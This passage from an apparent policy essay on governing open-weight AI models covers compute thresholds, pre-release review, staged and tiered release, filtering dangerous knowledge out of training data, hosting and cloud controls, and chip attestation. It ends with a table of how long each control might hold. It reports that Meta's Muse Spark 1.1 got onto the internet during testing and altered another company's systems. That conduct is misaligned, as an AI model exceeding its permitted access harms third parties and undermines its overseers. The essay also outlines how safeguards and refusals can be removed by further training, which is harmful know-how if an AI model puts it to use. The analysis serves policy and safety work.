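K3 crosses the European threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, which is likely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report for each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law applies to both open and closed models and doesn't let the state block a release. But neither K3 nor Muse Spark Open would reach 10^26 operations in its main training run, even with 50 trillion tokens. A threshold based on operations covers the leading developers but can miss followers that spend less on training and publish their best models.

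The American government's review of new models is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the exemption should end. He opposes a general ban on open models but thinks the reasons for reviewing closed models apply to open ones too.

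MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During security testing, it got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, four weeks after it began selling the model. By then it was already planning to publish the weights of a later version. MacCarthy finds it absurd that a decision to publish the later model's weights should exempt it from the same tests.

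The usual objection is that anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from published weights, so testing a model with its safeguards on proves little. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example through fine-tuning services. This reply is weak because, as Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the provider of a closed model can detect such an attack and withdraw access. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and released gpt-oss after concluding that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

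High training costs make such reviews practical, because there are few developers to review and a test costs little compared with a frontier training run. Testing would be a heavier burden on a university with a small model, which is a good reason to exempt small models but not all open-weight models. The review loses its effect when a developer not subject to it publishes an equally capable model. MacCarthy would therefore require every model, foreign or domestic, to undergo review before entering the American market. He thinks this would also give the United States something to offer China in talks.

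### Releasing a model in stages or tiers

In a staged release, a developer publishes a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or holds the weights back for a while, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The delay helps only if defenders use it, ideally with early access to the model.

Under tiered release, the conditions for access depend on what the model can do. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities and could be open. Models for research might require users to register, with stricter checks as capability rises. The public could not download frontier models, but vetted organisations could use them under supervision. An outside body would give each model four ratings, one each for its capability, its autonomy, the field it is for, and its intended use and safety record combined. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get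 a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

Tse and colleagues reach a milder conclusion. Their framework would set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because developers of closed models can reduce some of the risk after release through safeguards and access controls. Z.ai co-wrote the framework in the same year it published GLM-5.3.

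An intermediate tier, in which approved users download the weights, is fragile because the weights can leak, as those of the first LLaMA did. The top tier, in which the model stays on a server, is more secure, but a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere then has to use a weaker model. The top tier also works for any one model only until somebody publishes an equally capable one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

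Safeguards would hold up better after a model's weights are published if the model had no dangerous knowledge for them to suppress. One approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns certain dangerous information.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks, and it added less than 1% to the computation required.

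The protection had two important weaknesses. The models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web is less well protected. The attempts to restore the knowledge also used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and a well-funded group with the right text could go further.

Anthropic got a more modest result in 2025 when it filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing.

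Filters miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this by training models so that the unwanted knowledge collected in particular parameters, which they then deleted. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. The experiments used small models, so the ratio may differ for one the size of K3.

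These methods suit biology better than hacking. A model can do most useful work without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but finding a security hole takes largely the same skills as fixing it. Even in biology, some legitimate researchers would lose a useful tool. Özcan and colleagues note the criticism that unlearning and tamper-resistant designs either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to defeat, though they think it is too early to dismiss either approach.

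High training costs help here, because an attacker who can't restore the filtered knowledge cheaply would have to train a new model. But the developer has to be willing to filter the training data, and has to do it before training begins. Filtering also protects only that developer's model, so someone who wants the missing ability can wait for another company to release a model that has it.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and chips

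MacCarthy thinks American law could still restrict a model that had failed its tests, even after its weights were published. The law could apply to sites such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the servers where people run large models. He compares a ban to laws against guns or child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

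The comparison is fair for casual users, and many companies would stop using a banned model at once. The comparison holds less well for people determined to get one, since they need to succeed only once. Takedown requests did not stop LLaMA from spreading, and Chinese sites could go on hosting K3. Takedowns also affect research, because Hugging Face carries thousands of models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, and safety researchers study these too.

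After publication, a model's size matters more than its training cost. Few people own the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, so most users have to go through a company that has an address, a contract and a payment record. A government could forbid that company to offer a particular model and require it to check customers who rent large numbers of chips. However, a company that only rents out machines may not know which model is on them, because customers can load any file and keep it encrypted.

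Regulators can't trace the use of a small model this way. Once a six-gigabyte model file is on a laptop, its owner can run it without a provider that regulators could contact.

This extra control over large models lasts only while a capability needs a large model. If the number of chips required halved every eight months, as the compute needed for training has, it would fall from 64 to one in four years. It may fall faster. If Z.ai is right about GLM-5.4, developers cut the model size needed to match K3's performance about fourfold in four months. A patient user can already do without a cloud company, as the hobbyist who ran K3 at three tokens a second showed.

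Gomes would put the control into the chips. In the proposals he reviews, a chip could produce a signed record of what it had run (attestation), limit large jobs that lack such a record, or stop working outside an approved country. A regulator could then detect large-scale retraining of an open model even without controlling the file. Gomes would combine these checks with testing before release, legal liability for companies that deploy altered models, and an international body with a role like the IAEA's in nuclear inspections.

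Such chips would have to replace millions that lack the checks, and owners would keep the old ones for years. China is unlikely to build American checks into its own chips, and foreign buyers might choose Huawei to avoid them. It is also hard to tell a training job's purpose from its records, since adapting a model to a minority language can look much like removing its safeguards. Inspectors would therefore have to examine a lot of lawful private work, and Gomes accepts that civil liberties would need protection. The high cost of training strengthens the case for checks on large training runs, but it doesn't help catch someone making small changes to a finished model.

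### How long each control holds

The table ranks the controls by how long each might keep one new capability out of public hands or, where the weights are already public, limit their use. The durations are rough estimates based on the evidence above and on the assumption that Chinese developers keep publishing.

| Control | How long it might hold | What ends it | Do high training costs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
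| Checks built into chips | several years, but only once most chips have them | old or Chinese chips, smaller models | yes, for large training runs |
| Cloud companies' checks on large models | one to four years for ordinary users, much less for well-funded groups | compression, smaller models, private servers | only if the model is also expensive to run |
| Limits on chips and data centres | six months to a year | Chinese chips, smuggling, cheaper training | yes |
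| Defences against distillation | a few months, a year at most | another strong model to copy | they raise both the value of the defence and the reward for beating it |
| Filtered training data | three to eight months | an unfiltered model of equal ability | yes |
| Tests and duties before release | three to eight months | a release from outside the law's reach | yes, because there are few developers to supervise |
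| Staged release | two weeks to several months | the developer's own schedule, or a rival's release | slightly |
| Removal from hosting sites | days | copies elsewhere | no |
| Refusals trained into the weights | days at most | further training by a user | no |
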